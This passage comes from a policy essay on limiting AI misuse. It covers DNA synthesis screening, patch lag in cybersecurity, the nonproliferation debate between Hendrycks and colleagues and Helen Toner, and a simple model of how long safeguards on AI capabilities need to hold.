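Coverage would have to reach about 93% for screening to stop 90% of harmful orders. If every attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen, the required factor stays at 900 in every row except the first.

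In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four repaired tools on a harder set of orders based on 5,505 sequences. Two tools performed well enough without further changes. A third missed too many threats and the fourth flagged too many harmless sequences, but newer versions of both did better. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both function and evade the repaired software.

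The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known threats, but none is ready for use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for perhaps many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually weaken this protection.

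### Who must screen in 2026

US law still leaves a large gap in DNA screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* supports a government policy on screening for federally funded science but says that Congress has yet to cover other buyers. The policy applies to people the government already knows, who are unlikely to include someone planning an attack. It can still help indirectly if suppliers that want grantees' business decide to screen every order.

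A Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would close much of the gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The bill would also set up a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test biosecurity tools.

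A US law does not bind a supplier that operates and sells entirely abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that if foreign companies had to screen before selling to American customers, many might adopt the same system everywhere. That would extend screening without a treaty, but it would not reach a supplier that does not seek American customers.

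### Early access for defenders in cybersecurity

Cyberattacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker needs little beyond a computer and a network connection. The main barrier outside the model is the target's own security. If the target's owner repairs a flaw before an attack, no attacker can use it, including those with an open-weight model, whereas a single developer's safeguards only restrict people using that developer's models.

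AI developers try to speed up repairs by giving defenders their strongest models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both give selected defenders capabilities the companies withhold from the public. The defenders can look for flaws in important software and fix them while attackers still have weaker tools. Bernardi and colleagues recommended this approach in 2024, reasoning that widely available models may lag behind the best ones and that defenders could take advantage of the gap.

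Early access speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes, but a fix protects a system only after somebody installs it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the delay "patch lag". Browsers such as Chrome have little patch lag because they update often. Power and water systems may go without a fix for years or even decades because operators can't interrupt them, they depend on old software, or the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

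Suppose defenders fix a flaw on the day they get early access, and attackers get an equally good model four to seven months later, the lag that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for cyber abilities in July 2026. If a constant share of the remaining systems install the fix each month, the systems still exposed are:

| Time for half of the systems to install the fix | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
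|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 2 years | 89% | 82% |

A head start of a few months is enough to protect software that updates quickly, but most systems that update slowly are still exposed when it ends, and finding vulnerabilities faster does little to help them.

Early access can temporarily put operators who are slow to install fixes at greater risk. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and an open-weight model has already turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. If early access produces a thousand fixes in a month, operators who can install only ten are left with 990 newly public weaknesses. Defenders can reduce this problem by delivering fixes to the slowest operators before publishing the details, although the details may leak.

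When operators can't install a fix, they can limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, spare capacity in critical systems, and drills for restarting a power grid. These measures cost more than a software update, but they also work against flaws that nobody has found.

### Should governments stop dangerous capabilities from spreading?

Barriers outside the model take time to build, so governments must decide how hard to try to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading in the meantime. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI somewhat like nuclear material. They propose tracking powerful AI chips, securing the weights of dangerous models against theft, and making developers prevent misuse through safeguards, identity checks and legal liability. They also want countries to agree not to release the weights of models that match expert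 virologists.

Their argument depends on whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, they think it should spread widely. But they believe attackers have the advantage in biology, where a pathogen can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and in attacks on critical infrastructure, where defenders must fix every flaw but an attacker needs to find only one. Giving both sides the same model would then increase the expected damage.

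In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. She also criticizes supporters of open models who think it is enough to show that restrictions would fail, because the danger would remain. But she does not think governments can restrict access for long.

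Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the best models of the day from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford them, but a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a particular virus, gets cheaper every year. She says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

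Earlier models followed a similar pattern. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given level of AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

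Toner therefore proposes using the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences. For cyberattacks, these include helping infrastructure operators change their practices and building the best models' abilities into widely used security software. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the list only as a sketch.

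The two sides are closer than Toner's essay suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, though Toner reads them as wanting to restrict access indefinitely. Toner supports short delays before developers release dangerous abilities openly. The two sides disagree mainly about how long restrictions can work and how much intrusion they justify.

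Slow patching is a problem for both Hendrycks and colleagues and Toner. It supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that infrastructure is hard to defend, but it also means that delaying access to the capability by a few months won't help much. Restrictions would have to hold for years, and Toner's evidence on falling costs suggests that they probably can't. But if operators need years to repair their systems, the buffer Toner describes will often end before they finish.

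### How long must safeguards hold?

If Toner is right, a safeguard on a particular ability needs to be highly reliable only for a limited period. It has to hold until society can withstand attackers who have that ability with no safeguards at all. Let *L* be the time between the first protected model with the ability and the first equally capable unprotected one, *W* the warning that defenders get before the protected model appears, and *B* the time they need to build defences. The time without adequate protection is:

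*gap = B − W − L, or zero if this is negative*

In the worked example, unrestricted access adds 0.75 successes a month. The table assumes that an unprotected model appears after six months, that every attacker then switches to it, and that the defences work completely once they are ready.

| Time to build defences | Warning before the protected model appears | Gap | Added successes during the gap |
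|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None | 0 |
| 10 months | None | 4 months | 3 |
| 10 months | 6 months | None | 0 |
| 27 months | None | 21 months | 15.75 |
| 27 months | 6 months | 15 months | 11.25 |

According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team behind the DNA screening study took ten months to develop and distribute its repair. Cotton's bill was introduced 27 months after October 2023, the date of the screening practices that the MIT team tested, and it still had to pass before it could require anything.

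When there is a gap, closing it sooner can prevent more harm than improving the safeguards. Safeguards that reduce risk by a factor of 90 let through 0.05 added successes during the six protected months, and a factor of 900 lowers that to 0.005. That improvement prevents 0.045 successes, while finishing the defences one month earlier prevents 0.75, about 17 times as many. But if each success is an epidemic, avoiding a further 4.5% chance of one is also worth a great deal of effort, and the developer can improve its safeguards without waiting for a legislature.

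Better forecasting has the same effect on the gap as a longer delay. Toner praises AI companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons, because a clear warning lets defenders start before the ability is widespread. She thought that such warnings already existed for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that work on defences should therefore begin. A government that waits for the first attack loses all of *W* and may also use up much of *L*.

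The limited period applies separately to each ability. A company that releases a more capable model every four months starts a new period with each release, so its newest abilities always need strong safeguards. If defences take ten months to build, two or three sets of defences will usually be in development at once, often drawing on the same experts. The company can relax its safeguards on older abilities as defences arrive, which would restore some of the access that biologists and security staff have lost.

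Finished defences also have to be very effective. Once attackers can easily switch to an unprotected model, safeguards on other models no longer reduce the risk, and outside barriers have to reduce it by the full factor of 900. DNA screening with complete coverage and a 97% success rate would reduce it by a factor of about 33. Other measures, such as police work, disease monitoring and vaccines, would together have to reduce the remaining risk by another factor of 27.

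### When there is too little time, or no defence

The redesigned proteins show how short the buffer can be. The design tools were open source, so attackers could already use them when the researchers discovered the weakness, which made *L* zero. The team kept its findings confidential for ten months while it worked on the repair. This secrecy protected the public only as long as no attacker made the same discovery.

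Toner writes that the buffer could also disappear if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. No developer could withdraw those models, and tests of newer ones would give defenders no warning. She also doubts that adaptation would work if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval.

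Public institutions are often slow even when the danger is well understood. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the harms of smoking. They describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. A cycle that takes years can work for a harm that builds up slowly and can be reversed, but it is poorly suited to one that does permanent damage the first time. Private defenders may be ready long before a public program starts, because a hospital can buy a generator and a software company can use a better model to check its code without any new law.

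For some harms, defenders may never catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many viruses still have no cure. They also cite scientists' calls to halt work toward "mirror bacteria". These organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules and might evade the immune defences of people and other living things. The precedent they give is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield despite large investments.

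In such cases *B* has no known end, so safeguards would have to stay highly reliable indefinitely. Partial defences still help. If protective equipment and early detection permanently halved the damage from each success, the required factor would fall from 900 to 450. But safeguards on a hosted model cannot provide that factor once anyone can download an equally capable model. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to prohibit the release of certain model weights is best justified for these few abilities, although Toner's argument about falling costs suggests the prohibition would get harder to enforce every year.
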